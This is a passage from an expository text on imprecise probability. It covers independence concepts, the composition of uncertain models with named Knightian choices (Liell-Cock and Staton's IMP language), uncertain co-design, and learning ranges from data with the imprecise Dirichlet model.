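Irrelevance suits diagnosis on a tree, because an agent that infers causes from effects can then use the message-passing algorithm with any number of variables and any number of values for each. Its bounds will be wider than those of the strong extension, as they were in the storm example. They are still useful to a modeller who believes in strong independence but cannot compute its bounds, because the irrelevant extension always contains the strong one. The strong bounds therefore lie inside the algorithm's interval, and any single Bayesian network chosen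 from the rows gives a value inside the strong bounds. The modeller can try several such networks and compare the range of their values with the algorithm's interval to see how much precision the shortcut could be losing.

Strong independence has the computational advantage on polytrees whose variables are all binary, thanks to the 2U algorithm. It is also the easier choice for moderately connected graphs, because each candidate is a Bayesian network that existing software can evaluate. De Bock shows how to break some larger problems under irrelevance into local ones, even when the graph is not a tree, but whatever does not decompose needs an exponentially large linear program. Two-way epistemic independence is practical only for small networks or parts of larger ones.

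Under all three independence concepts, adding a new variable below the existing ones takes little extra computation, because the agent can leave it out of all other calculations until there is evidence about it or its descendants. Adding a second parent to an existing variable takes more work. It requires a new table for that variable, and it can turn a tree into a polytree. Diagnosis under irrelevance takes linear time in a tree but is NP-hard in a polytree.

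## When components share a source of ignorance

The roadside sensor in the previous section had two rows with the same range, and the bounds on its reports depended on whether both rows shared a single unknown error rate. Components built by different people can also share an unknown. Their credal sets do not show whether they do, and in some methods of joining components, the order of the components unintentionally determines whether the unknown is treated as shared.

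### A fair coin and a Knightian coin

Let X be a fair coin, and let Y be a *Knightian* coin, whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that the coins match depends on whether the person who sets Y sees how X landed first. If they do, they can make the coins always match or never match, so the bounds on that probability are [0, 1]. If they must set Y before X is tossed, X will match it half the time whatever they choose, so the probability is exactly 0.5.

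The nested formula for the irrelevant product gives both answers, depending on the order of its steps. If the inner step minimizes over Y, the lowest probability that Y matches X is 0 for either result of X, so the outer average over X is also 0. If the inner step averages over X, the fair coin matches either setting of Y with probability 0.5, so the outer minimum over Y is also 0.5.

Each answer is right for its own situation, but in a modular world model neither component specifies which situation applies. If one module supplies the fair coin and another the Knightian coin, and neither uses the other's result, a programmer will expect to list them in either order. With the Knightian module first, the agent would pay 0.45 for a ticket on a match. If a colleague swaps the two modules, the agent will pay nothing for the same ticket, although neither module has changed. If the person who controls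 Y can see X, putting the Knightian module first is dangerous, because that person can make the ticket worthless.

Requiring irrelevance in both directions would restore 0.5 as the answer, because one of the two components is a single distribution. The problem affects methods that join components one after another, as computer programs usually do.

Shige Peng's theory of sublinear expectations, a branch of probability that starts from upper expectations, uses the nested formula to define independence. Y is independent from X if, for every quantity f,

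U(f(X, Y)) = U_X(U_Y(f(X, ·)))

This definition has a direction, and requiring it in both directions is very restrictive, as a calculation for two coins shows. Let X have a chance of heads in [a, b] and Y a chance in [c, d], with c less than d. If Y is independent from X, the joint model includes a distribution in which X has chance b of heads, and Y has chance d if X lands heads and c if X lands tails. Seeing heads on Y then raises the chance of heads on X from b to bd/(bd + (1 − b)c), which is greater than b unless b is 0 or 1. But if X is also independent from Y, its chance must stay in [a, b] however Y lands, so b must be 0 or 1. By a similar argument, a must also be 0 or 1. X is therefore either certain to land one way or wholly Knightian, with the interval [0, 1]. The argument also works with the coins exchanged.

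If neither result of either coin is certain, two coins can be mutually independent under Peng's definition only if both have exactly known chances or both are wholly Knightian. This rules out two coins with chances in [0.4, 0.5], as well as a fair coin and a Knightian one. Epistemic independence is a weaker requirement because it constrains only the bounds on each coin. Peng's definition fixes the whole joint model in each direction, so mutual independence requires two generally different models to be the same.

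### What a programmer expects of composition

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, treat order dependence as a problem of programming language design. They study a very small language that has variables, if-then-else and two commands for chance. One command tosses a fair coin. The other makes a *Knightian choice* by drawing a ball from a new urn, which holds an unknown number of balls marked "true" or "false" in unknown proportion. Each urn is used for only one draw, so nobody can learn its contents from repeated draws.

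They ask three things of the language:

- *Order.* Two steps that do not use each other's results can change places.
- *Dropping.* A step whose result nobody uses can be deleted.
- *Branching.* If both branches of an if-then-else begin with the same step, that step can move in front of the if-then-else, provided that the condition does not depend on it.

Ordinary probability meets all three requirements. A modeller can therefore draw a model as a diagram of boxes and wires without saying which box runs first, and can remove any box with no outgoing wires. Anyone who assembles a world model from parts relies on being able to do this, usually without noticing.

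### Two different models that the laws make equal

Suppose a fair coin picks one of two painters to paint a ball. The first painter can use red or green, and the second can use red or blue. In the *shared* model, both painters have received the same instruction, either "red" or "your other colour", and the agent does not know which. In the *separate* model, each painter has received their own instruction, and the agent knows neither.

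These models have different credal sets. In the shared model, the ball is either certain to be red or equally likely to be green or blue, and the credal set contains these two distributions and their mixtures. The separate model has two more extreme points, one with equal chances of red and green and one with equal chances of red and blue. Yet the three requirements turn the first model into the second:

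1. Begin with the shared model, which draws one instruction, tosses the coin and then paints the ball.
2. By the order law, toss the coin first and draw the instruction second.
3. By the branching law, move the draw inside the if-then-else, so that each painter's branch begins with a draw.
4. In the second branch, change the variable that holds the result from x to y. This is only a change of letter.
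5. By the dropping law in reverse, add a draw of y to the first branch and a draw of x to the second. Neither branch uses its new draw.
6. Both branches now begin with the same two draws, so the branching law moves these back in front of the if-then-else.
7. By the order law, move the coin toss to the end. The result is the separate model.

Any theory that satisfies all three requirements must therefore treat the two models as equal. The problem becomes visible at step 3, where the command to draw an instruction appears twice. The program does not specify whether both commands refer to the same urn.

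The leading earlier approach uses the *convex powerset monad*. A monad, in this setting, is a rule for passing the result of one uncertain step to the next. This one takes any distribution from the first step's credal set and, for each possible result, any distribution from the second step's credal set, then averages the second-step distributions using the first as weights. The new credal set contains every distribution obtained this way. The second step's distribution can therefore vary with the first step's result, just as the distribution of Y could vary with X in the irrelevant product. Under this rule, step 2 of the derivation fails, though all the later steps are valid. Once the coin toss comes first, the instruction may depend on it, so the credal set already has four extreme points. The theory is consistent but violates the order law, as in the example of the fair and Knightian coins.

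This is easy to get wrong. Liell-Cock and Staton point out that their example apparently contradicts a published lemma from 2008.

### How symmetry turns ignorance into a fair coin

A further natural requirement makes things worse. An agent that knows nothing about a Knightian coin should not care which side has which label. Write F(t, u) for the model that continues with t if a fair coin lands heads and with u if it lands tails, and K(t, u) for the same with a Knightian coin. The dropping law gives F(t, t) = t and K(t, t) = t. The order and branching laws together give an *interchange law*:

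F(K(s, t), K(u, v)) = K(F(s, u), F(t, v))

If we add the symmetry laws F(t, u) = F(u, t) and K(t, u) = K(u, t), it follows that

K(t, u) = F(K(t, u), K(t, u)) by dropping
= F(K(t, u), K(u, t)) by symmetry of K
= K(F(t, u), F(u, t)) by interchange
= K(F(t, u), F(t, u)) by symmetry of F
= F(t, u) by dropping

This derivation makes a Knightian coin equivalent to a fair coin, shrinking the agent's range for heads from [0, 1] to exactly 0.5. The problem arises in the second line, which swaps the labels in one branch but not the other. Swapping labels doesn't change the credal set of a single Knightian coin, but it does change how the coins in the two branches relate. If one unknown controls both coins, they always disagree after the swap.

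The first section distinguished an agent whose credal set is symmetric as a whole from an agent that believes the coin is fair. These laws erase the distinction, so a theory that wants to keep it has to give something up. Liell-Cock and Staton compare three earlier theories on this point:

| Earlier approach | Laws it gives up |
|---|---|
| Point process monad | Interchange, and K(t, t) = t |
| Powerdomain of indexed valuations | Interchange, and F(t, t) = t |
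| Convex powerset monad | Interchange |

The first approach suits programs that collect many results, such as database queries. A choice between two copies of an answer then leaves two copies, so K(t, t) should differ from t. The second gives up more for probability, since adding a coin toss that affects nothing can change the model. The convex powerset monad gives up the least and works directly with credal sets, which explains its popularity, but the law it gives up is interchange, which a modeller needs to swap modules.

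### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton fix this by naming every Knightian choice. Two commands refer to the same unknown exactly when they have the same name.

A model is then a table with one row for every setting of its names. Each row holds an ordinary probability distribution over the outcomes. In symbols, a model with the set of names A is a function

settings of A → distributions over outcomes

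If k names have two settings each, there are 2ᵏ rows. We recover the credal set by taking all the rows and their mixtures.

In the painters example, let a be the name of the first painter's instruction. In the separate model, let b be the name of the second painter's instruction. Suppose a bet pays 0 for red, 10 for green and −10 for blue.

| Model | Setting | Red | Green | Blue | Expected payoff |
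|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | a = red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared | a = other | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Separate | a = red, b = red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate | a = red, b = other | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −5 |
| Separate | a = other, b = red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5 |
| Separate | a = other, b = other | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The bet's lower and upper expectations are both 0 with the shared name, and −5 and 5 with separate names. In the shared model, the expected gain on green and the expected loss on blue always cancel. The bounds on each colour do not distinguish the two models, because both give [0, 1] for red and [0, 1/2] for green and blue.

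Names block both derivations. In the seven steps above, we may still change a variable from x to y in the second branch, but its draw keeps the name a, so the program never gains a second unknown. In the derivation from symmetry, swapping the two options of a Knightian choice now also means swapping the settings of its name. Doing this in only one branch explicitly changes the model, and the equation no longer holds without that change.

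To join two components, we first rename any names they share by accident, so that the two sets of names are disjoint. Each setting of the combined names then picks one row from each component, and we multiply the two distributions. The order of the components makes no difference. The fair coin and the Knightian coin need one name with two settings, and each setting gives a match probability of 0.5. To describe a person who sets Y after seeing X, we use two names, one for Y's result after heads and one for its result after tails. The four settings give match probabilities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the bounds are [0, 1]. We can therefore express both situations, and they differ in their names rather than in the order of their components.

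If two components have no name in common, joining them this way commits the modeller to strong independence. The rows of the joint table are products, and together with all their mixtures they form the strong product. The construction does not give the wider bounds of epistemic independence, so it is a poor fit for an expert who has judged only that the variables are irrelevant to each other.

A shared bias is harder to represent. For the two coins with chances in [0.4, 0.5], we can let one name set both chances to 0.4 or both to 0.5 and then toss the coins, but this leaves out the case where both chances are 0.45. Consider a bet that pays 0.9 if the first coin lands heads and costs 1 if both do. If both coins have chance p of heads, the bet's expectation is 0.9p − p², which is 0.2 at both ends of the range and 0.2025 in the middle. The named model gives exactly 0.2, while repetition independence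 gives [0.2, 0.2025]. Adding a third setting for 0.45 corrects the bounds for this bet, but no finite number of settings gives the right bounds for every bet, because the credal set for repetition independence has infinitely many extreme points. Liell-Cock and Staton consider only credal sets with finitely many extreme points, and list programs with unboundedly many Knightian choices as future work.

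### Tighter bounds

Liell-Cock and Staton prove that composing models with names always gives a credal set contained in the one from the convex powerset monad. This is because, when one step feeds into another, the monad allows a different setting of the second step's unknowns for each result of the first, while with names the same setting applies to every result. If the first step has ten possible results and the second has one unknown with two settings, there are 2¹⁰ combinations for the second step under the monad and two with names.

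Tighter bounds are better only if the unknown really stays the same. Giving the roadside sensor's error rate a single name yields the narrower of its two ranges, but if the sensor fails more often when the road is blocked, that range may exclude the truth. A modeller who is unsure whether two unknowns are the same can give them different names. Every setting of the shared model is also a setting of the separate one, so this can widen the bounds but cannot exclude anything the shared name would allow. Separate names also cover any correlation between the two settings, because the credal set includes all mixtures of the rows. They do not protect against an unknown that reacts to the outcome of a coin toss. To cover that case, the modeller needs a separate name for each outcome to which the unknown may react.

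### Why the credal set is no longer enough

Liell-Cock and Staton's second theorem shows that the extra information in names cannot, in general, be discarded after the components are joined. Their theory is *maximal*, meaning that treating any two of its different models as equal would either break the connection with credal sets or violate one of the laws of composition.

Suppose two modules depend on the same unknown a, which is either "up" or "down". The first module reports heads if a is up and tails if it is down, and the second does the opposite. Each module has the credal set [0, 1] for heads, so an agent that stores only credal sets will treat them as interchangeable. If a third module follows the same rule as the first, its report will always match the first module's and never the second's.

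The proof of the theorem turns this into a general test for any two models with the same names whose tables differ in at least one row. The test tosses a fair coin, then runs the model on heads or reports the setting of the names on tails. The report labels each row with its own setting, so every row becomes a separate extreme point of the new credal set. Two models with different tables therefore give different credal sets in this test, even if their original credal sets were the same.

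There are two obvious ways to forget the names anyway, but each violates a law. Suppose a module takes an input, such as the weather. We could treat two modules as equal if, for each input separately, some relabelling of the unknowns makes them agree. This leads back to the convex powerset monad and violates the order law. Or we could require one relabelling that works for all inputs. This violates the branching law, because the two branches of an if-then-else could then use different relabellings. Liell-Cock and Staton think the second option may still be useful for joining models that do not need a general if-then-else.

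The drawback for a modular world model is that a component's credal set no longer determines how the component combines with others. Its owner must also publish the names of its unknowns and the distribution for each setting of them. If two teams' modules both depend on the price of fuel, for example, the teams need a common name for it to get the tighter bounds. This is more work than exchanging tables of ranges, but it seems worthwhile, since the link between the modules is a fact about the world that the ranges don't contain.

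### IMP, a language with named unknowns

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) implements the theory as a working language, IMP, in about 1,200 lines of Haskell. In its program for Ellsberg's urn, the ball is red with probability 1/3. Otherwise, a Knightian choice named "split" decides between the other two colours. The program's type, a description that Haskell checks before running the program, lists "split" as a source of ignorance.

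These checks enforce the rule about disjoint names. If two parts that run one after the other both use the name "a", the program fails to compile with a duplicate-name error. Liell-Cock and Staton forbid this because it could mean either using the same result twice or drawing twice with the same unknown bias. A programmer who wants to use one module twice, for example for a robot's first and second move, adds a different tag to its names each time. The two branches of an if-then-else may share a name, since only one of them runs. Liell-Cock and Staton considered renaming everything automatically, but this could separate, without warning, unknowns that the programmer meant to link.

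IMP compiles each program into *binary decision diagrams*. Such a diagram represents a logical condition as a series of yes-or-no questions, where each answer leads to another question or to a final "true" or "false". There is one diagram for each possible result of the program, and each coin toss becomes a question. A method called *weighted model counting* then computes the probability of a result from the bottom of its diagram upwards:

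value = weight of "no" × value of the "no" branch + weight of "yes" × value of the "yes" branch

Languages for ordinary probability already work this way. IMP differs only in leaving the weights of Knightian questions open until the agent asks for bounds. When the compiler encounters a name for the second time, it reuses the existing question. In the painters example, the diagram for red in the shared model therefore reduces to one question, whether a is "red", because the fair coin no longer matters. With separate names, the diagram keeps three questions.

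There are three ways to get bounds from the same diagrams.

*Exact enumeration* tries every setting of the names and reports the smallest and largest values. With k names, this takes 2ᵏ rounds of counting. Computing exact bounds is #P-hard in general, which roughly means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle. Enumeration is practical when a model has few sources of ignorance, as many do.

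*Gradient search* starts with a weight of 0.5 for each Knightian question and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that raises or lowers the expectation. Each step takes little computation because one round of counting gives both the expectation and its slope. But the search can stop too early. Two separately named Knightian coins match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the slope of this formula is zero in every direction when p and q are both 0.5. The search starts at that point, so it never moves and returns 0.5, although the correct bounds are [0, 1]. Liell-Cock and Staton mention restarting from random points as the standard remedy. Stopping early makes the reported interval too narrow, which is the dangerous kind of error for a cautious agent.

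The fastest method, *interval arithmetic*, gives each Knightian answer the weight [0, 1] and needs only one round of counting per diagram. Its bounds always contain the correct ones, but they can be much wider because the method doesn't require the weights of "yes" and "no" to add up to 1. It also evaluates each result's diagram separately, which loses the link recorded by the shared name, so one unknown can take different values in different diagrams. For the shared model of the painters, it gives the bet an expectation in [−5, 5] instead of [0, 0].

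Liell-Cock and Staton compared the methods on versions of Ellsberg's urn with 2 to 15 colours. The time for exact enumeration roughly doubles with each added colour, while the times for gradient search and interval arithmetic grow much more slowly. Gradient search stayed accurate only up to nine colours. An agent could try interval arithmetic first and use exact enumeration when the wide bounds from interval arithmetic don't settle a decision.

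Some sources of ignorance don't affect the answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. If the car is behind the contestant's door, the host can open either of the others, and nobody knows which one the host prefers. This preference is a named unknown in IMP's program, but the probability of winning by switching is still [2/3, 2/3].

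Liell-Cock and Staton contrast IMP with *noDice*, a 2026 extension of the probabilistic language Dice by Tobias Gürtler and Benjamin Lucien Kaminski. noDice adds an unnamed unknown coin toss and has state-of-the-art inference algorithms. Without names, each unknown choice is local to the place where it occurs in the program, and the order law fails. This design suits unknown choices made by an opponent who can see everything that has happened so far, but it is less suitable for unknown constants that several modules share.

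The order problem can reappear inside the algorithm, because a method that takes averages and maximums in the same pass through a diagram can give wrong answers if the diagram's questions are in the wrong order. IMP avoids this by fixing the Knightian settings before each round of counting, so that it only has to compute averages.

### Uncertain parts in engineering design

Engineers face similar questions when they design a machine from parts whose exact performance they do not know. In *monotone co-design*, each part is a *design problem*, a list of which resources are enough to provide which functions. An electric car's battery provides power in return for cost and mass, and its chassis uses power to carry a load at a given speed. The battery is part of that load, so the two problems form a loop. The theory has rules for connecting parts in series, in parallel and in loops.

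*Composable Uncertainty in Symmetric Monoidal Categories for Design Problems* (Furter, Huang and Zardini, 2026) gives a general method for adding uncertainty to such systems. Each part becomes a function from a parameter to a set, an interval or a probability distribution of possible parts. When two parts are joined, the result depends on both parameters, much as a joint model depends on two disjoint sets of names. The designer can add a function that feeds one parameter into several parts. This matters for a soft robot arm, the paper's example, because the stiffness of the material affects both the hardware and the controller. A softer material needs less driving force, but a stiffer one makes the arm easier to control. If the designer treated the two effects as separate unknowns, the best case would combine a soft arm for the hardware with a stiff arm for the controller.

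Furter and colleagues also apply the method to imprecise probability. A component is a set of complete conditional tables, and joining two components means combining every table in one set with every table in the other. This keeps the order law, since each combination fixes a whole table before any outcome is known. But it does not allow a general if-then-else, because the possible values of each row don't determine which complete tables are possible. Joining two separately described branches therefore loses any link between them, as happened with the roadside sensor.

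The timing of choices matters for the designer as well. Huang, Furter and Zardini (2025), in *On Composable and Parametric Uncertainty in Systems Co-Design*, point out that the usual rule for a free choice between two uncertain parts assumes the designer chooses after learning how good each part is. Suppose each of two motors can lift the required load with probability 0.5, independently of the other. A designer who can test both before choosing succeeds with probability 0.75, but one who must order a motor first succeeds with probability 0.5. If a model leaves out when the designer chooses, it may overstate the probability of success.

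*Distributional Uncertainty and Adaptive Decision-Making in System Co-design* (Huang and Zardini, 2026) extends the theory to designs made in stages, where later choices can depend on what the designer has observed, and illustrates it with the design of a drone. Huang and Zardini represent uncertainty with single probability distributions over design problems and leave sets of distributions to future work.

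### ARIA's interest

Both of Liell-Cock and Staton's papers received support from Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Liell-Cock and Staton also credit discussions at ARIA workshops in 2023 and 2024, where imprecise probability was a prominent topic, and thank participants including Vanessa Kosoy and David Dalrymple (davidad), who led the programme. The programme's goal is to provide mathematical guarantees for AI systems. This explains the interest in this work, since such a guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the world behind it, and people will have to build any large model in parts.

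The programme has changed considerably since then. In an interview dated 28 November (ARIA, 2025), its leadership said it had stopped the selection process for the second technical area and planned to widen the first, which had focused on control systems for physical machines, into a toolkit for mathematical assurance. The new scope includes software and hardware verification and auditable multi-agent systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the third area, on applications, is shifting its main focus to cybersecurity, and that the programme is entering a new phase after davidad's leadership.

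ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now divides the programme into two technical areas. The first covers long-term bets on theory and infrastructure, and the second pays teams to apply existing methods to real problems. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still lists funding as open. Research on joining uncertain models fits best in the first area, which the changes have enlarged, but this research applies less directly to the new focus on cybersecurity than it did to the control of physical systems.

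## Learning the components from separate data

So far, the ranges for every component have been given. An agent has to learn them from records, and the ranges in the storm network are about as wide as a short record would make them.

### From counts to a range

The *imprecise Dirichlet model*, which Peter Walley introduced in 1996, turns counts into a credal set. If an outcome occurred n times in N trials, its probability on the next trial lies between

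n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s)

where s is a positive number that the modeller chooses. One can think of s as a number of extra trials whose results nobody saw. The lower bound assumes that none of them had the outcome, and the upper bound assumes that all of them did. The urn with 5 red, 2 white and 3 unknown balls has the same range for red, [0.5, 0.8], as this model gives after 5 reds in 7 draws with s = 3.

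With s = 2, 6 successes in 10 trials give [6/12, 8/12], or about [0.50, 0.67], and 40 in 100 give [40/102, 42/102], or about [0.39, 0.41]. The interval's width is s/(N + s), so for a fixed s it depends only on the number of trials, N. Observing 8 heads in 18 tosses would give the coins' range of [0.4, 0.5]. Records of 8 or 18 cases, such as 4 blocked roads in 8 storms, would also give the intervals in every row of the storm network.

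The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. A *Dirichlet distribution* is a prior over the unknown chances of several outcomes. It has the same effect as s imaginary earlier trials, of which a share tᵢ had outcome i. After the real data, the expected chance of outcome i is

(nᵢ + s·tᵢ)/(N + s)

A Bayesian has to choose the shares, and usually makes them equal. But with equal shares, an outcome's starting probability depends on how the modeller groups the outcomes, as *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) points out. Red starts with probability 1/2 if the alternatives are "red" and "not red", and 1/3 if the modeller splits "not red" into blue and yellow. The imprecise model keeps s fixed and allows every possible set of shares. The probability range for red is then the same under both groupings, both at the start, when it is [0, 1], and after any data.

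Like repetition independence, the model assumes that one unknown chance governs all the trials. In the urn experiment for that judgement, complete ignorance about the urn's composition prevented learning. The Dirichlet priors are just informative enough to allow it. With s = 2 and no data, the upper probability of heads followed by tails is 1/6, compared with 1/4 for a fair coin. The agent therefore expects the tosses to resemble one another, which is why it can learn from them.

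The model also corresponds to a simple mass function, which gives nᵢ/(N + s) to each outcome and the remaining s/(N + s) to the set of all outcomes. A modeller who receives only a table of ranges needs more care to rebuild a mass function from it. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* gives an example in which a cause has four possible values, each with probability in [0.2, 0.3]. One mass function reproduces all four ranges but gives an effect a lower probability of 0.54, although the ranges allow a probability as low as 0.52.

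### How quickly the range should narrow

Walley suggested a value of s between 1 and 2. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) recommends choosing s by deciding how much of the initial imprecision should remain after one observation, and reports that one half is a frequent choice. For the range of a single outcome's probability, s = 1 leaves one half and s = 2 leaves two thirds. The range from a larger s always contains the range from a smaller s, so a modeller who is unsure can choose the larger value.

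The usual values of s can be too small for rare events. Suppose an expert puts the chance that a pump fails at between 0.01 and 0.05, which restricts the prior share of failures to that range. The pump then gets through 20 trials without a failure. This is weak evidence, since a pump with a failure chance of 0.05 would do so more than a third of the time. With s = 2, the upper bound still drops from 0.05 to 2 × 0.05/22, or about 0.005. With s = 20, it drops only to 0.025. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) found the same problem in reliability data and concluded that a model with s = 2 learns too fast from zero counts. It proposed using a range of values for s.

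A more serious misunderstanding is to read the range as a bound on the underlying chance of success. After 40 successes in 100 trials, [0.39, 0.41] bounds the probability of success on the next trial, and its width reflects only how much the choice of prior still matters. A conventional 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying chance runs from about 0.30 to 0.50. If that chance is 0.45, an agent that sells tickets on success at 0.42 loses 0.03 per ticket on average, and it can keep losing for a long time before new data correct its range.

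The strong product is safe only if each component contains the true distribution, so a modeller who plans to use it should prefer confidence intervals. But these intervals get wider as the number of components grows. To be 95 percent sure that all twenty components of a model contain the truth, one can require 99.75 percent confidence for each, which widens the interval after 40 successes in 100 trials to about [0.25, 0.55]. In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) describe this division of the confidence level as a practical limitation of learning robust models of large environments.

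### What a long record guarantees

The assumption that the chance of heads is fixed may be wrong. Suppose an agent instead keeps the range [0.4, 0.5] for every toss, whatever the results of earlier tosses. Earlier tosses are then epistemically irrelevant to later ones, and the chance of heads may change from toss to toss within the range. The agent never learns anything about the next toss from earlier ones, but it can still predict the average of many tosses.

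De Cooman and Miranda proved laws of large numbers under this kind of irrelevance, and Cozman (2010), in *Concentration inequalities and laws of large numbers under epistemic and regular irrelevance*, sharpened them. Let each quantity lie between 0 and 1, and let L and U be the averages of their lower and upper expectations. For n observations and any margin ε,

lower probability of (L − ε < sample mean < U + ε) ≥ 1 − 2·exp(−2nε²)

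For 1,000 tosses and a margin of 0.05, the share of heads therefore lies between 0.35 and 0.55 with a lower probability of at least 0.986. As n grows, this lower probability approaches 1 for any positive margin. Irrelevance in one direction, from the past to the future, is sufficient. Cozman shows that the laws hold under a weaker condition, that the past never moves the expectation of the next quantity outside its original bounds.

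Unlike an ordinary law of large numbers, this one does not guarantee that the sample mean settles down. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.4 for 10 tosses, 0.5 for the next 100, 0.4 for the next 1,000, and so on, with each block ten times as long as the last. The share of heads will swing between about 0.41 and 0.49 forever. After 1,110 tosses, an agent using the imprecise Dirichlet model would have a range of about [0.408, 0.410] for the chance of heads, just before 10,000 tosses with a chance of 0.5. An agent needs a reason to think that the chance stays fixed before it lets the range narrow as the number of tosses grows.

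In its behavioural reading of the law, *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) states roughly that the further ahead a coherent agent looks, the more strongly it should believe that its average gain from the bets it accepts will not be negative.

In one of Cozman's two examples where the law fails, the agent checks irrelevance only after histories with positive lower probability. Its credal set is the convex hull of three distributions. The first always gives 1. The second gives an endless run of 0s with probability 0.1 and an endless run of 1s otherwise. Under the third, draws are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.9. The first distribution gives probability zero to any history that contains a 0, so the agent checks only histories made up entirely of 1s, and its range for a 1 stays at [0.9, 1] after each of them. But under the second distribution, the average stays at 0 forever with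 probability 0.1. An agent that ignores histories of lower probability zero to save work therefore loses the law's guarantee.

The other example concerns quantities without a fixed maximum, such as costs. The nth quantity is n or −n, with probability 1/(2n) each, and 0 otherwise. Each has an expectation of exactly 0, but rare and ever larger values prevent the average from staying close to 0. Cozman proves that the law holds for unbounded quantities if their variances have a common upper bound and their lower and upper expectations stay within a fixed distance of each other.

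### What separate records leave open

Suppose one laboratory tosses coin X a million times, another tosses coin Y a million times, and both find a chance of heads of 0.45. The two coins have never been tossed together. Every joint distribution with these marginals makes the two records equally probable, so the records are no evidence for one over another. The probability that the coins match can be anything from 0.1 to 1. It is 0.505 if the coins are independent, but independence is an additional premise that has to come from knowledge of the mechanism.

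*Factored* models describe a state by several components and learn how each one changes. Research on these models measures the error that results from wrongly assuming the components are independent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a guarantee of the form ε + E. More data can make ε arbitrarily small, and the amount needed grows with the sum of the components' table sizes rather than with the exponentially larger size of the whole table. E comes from the dependence that the factorisation leaves out, and no amount of data lowers it.

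Testing the premise requires records of paired tosses. For the coins with ranges of [0.4, 0.5], strong independence implies that every pair matches with probability at least 0.5. Suppose the coins match in only 45.5 percent of 740 pairs. By the one-sided form of Cozman's inequality, a match rate this low has a probability of at most 5 percent under strong independence, even if both biases shift between pairs. Learning each coin's range took only 18 tosses, so checking a link between components can take far more data than learning the components.

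One could instead test whether the four joint frequencies factorise, but a mixture of factorising distributions need not factorise. If the two biases rose and fell together over many days, the pooled records will show a link even when the tosses on each day were unconnected. Distinguishing this from a connection between the tosses themselves requires tossing both coins many times while the biases stay fixed.

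Joint data can thus count against strong independence, but they cannot rule out epistemic independence in favour of strong independence. A long-run match rate of 5/11 is possible under epistemic independence but not under strong independence, while a rate of 0.51 is possible under both. The independent natural extension contains the strong product, so every record that fits the strong product also fits the extension.

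A record also cannot confirm epistemic independence, because that is a property of the agent's whole credal set, and the frequencies from a stable process approach a single distribution. In the distribution with a match rate of 5/11, Y's chance of heads is 0.4 after heads on X and 0.5 after tails. An agent that learned this from many pairs would know that X is relevant to Y. Its earlier judgement of independence was not mistaken, because it described what the agent knew at the time. A record can refute that judgement only if a conditional frequency falls outside the component's range. This happens in the earlier example where X was fair and Y's chance of heads was 0.4 or 0.5 depending on X. When Y lands tails, X lands heads about 54.5 percent of the time, which is outside [0.4, 0.5].

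Even a few joint observations can be more useful than a careful choice of independence judgement. If 18 pairs include 9 matches, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives a match the range [0.45, 0.55] without assuming independence. Epistemic independence gave [5/11, 5/9], which is almost the same width. If a decision depends on how two modules compare, a short joint record is therefore worth collecting. This does not scale to many modules, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of modules.

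### Learning through an imperfect sensor

With the imprecise Dirichlet model, an agent can start with the range [0, 1] for each outcome and still learn, instead of staying there. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) showed in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that this depends on perfect observation. Walley called the model's starting point *near-ignorance*, because the agent has no opinion about the next outcome but does have opinions about some other quantities, like the pairs of tosses above.

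Their example is a medical test with known error rates. The agent wants to know the proportion of people who are ill but sees only test results. If false positives and false negatives are both possible, the agent's range for the probability that the next person is ill remains [0, 1] after any number of tests.

Suppose the roadside sensor has a known error rate of 0.1 and reports a blocked road on 50 days out of 100. If the agent had seen the road itself blocked on 50 days, its range for the chance of a blocked road would be [0.49, 0.51]. With the sensor, all 50 reports could be errors and the road might never have been blocked. The data are about 10²² times more probable if the chance is one half than if it is zero, but some priors in the set put enough weight on chances near zero to outweigh this evidence. Others do the same for chances near one, so the agent's range stays at [0, 1]. With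 direct observation, the range can narrow because a single blocked day gives the data probability zero if the chance is exactly zero.

Any positive error rate, even one in a billion, prevents learning completely, but in ordinary Bayesian statistics an analyst can safely ignore such a tiny error rate.

Piatti and colleagues work out exactly when an agent using the imprecise Dirichlet model learns about a hidden variable. The upper probability of a value falls below 1 only if the agent has seen a result that this value could not have produced. The lower probability rises above 0 only if the agent has seen a result that no other value could have produced. So if a test has no false positives but sometimes misses an illness, one positive result raises the lower probability of illness above 0 and leaves the upper probability at 1.

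This is a serious problem for an agent that perceives the world through sensors, and Piatti and colleagues suggest that all observation may be of this kind. They conclude that researchers should look for very weak starting beliefs that are still stronger than near-ignorance. Keeping the prior share of each outcome above some small minimum would allow learning, but the minimum is as hard to justify as the starting range of [0.01, 0.99] for the three cameras. The agent could instead learn the chance of a "blocked" report, since it observes reports directly, and use it to calculate the chance of a blocked road. If the chance of a "blocked" report is in [0.49, 0.51] and the error rate is 0.1, the chance of a blocked road is in about [0.488, 0.512]. This method amounts to a stronger prior about the road. It also shows that the data were informative and that the extreme priors caused the failure.

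### Missing records

An agent may also learn from records with gaps. Suppose a courier's log of 100 deliveries has 40 marked late, 50 marked punctual and 10 left blank. The usual assumption is that entries go missing *at random*, meaning that whether an entry is missing does not depend on what it would have shown. The agent can then drop the blanks, and the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives the probability of a late delivery the range [40/92, 42/92], or about [0.435, 0.457].

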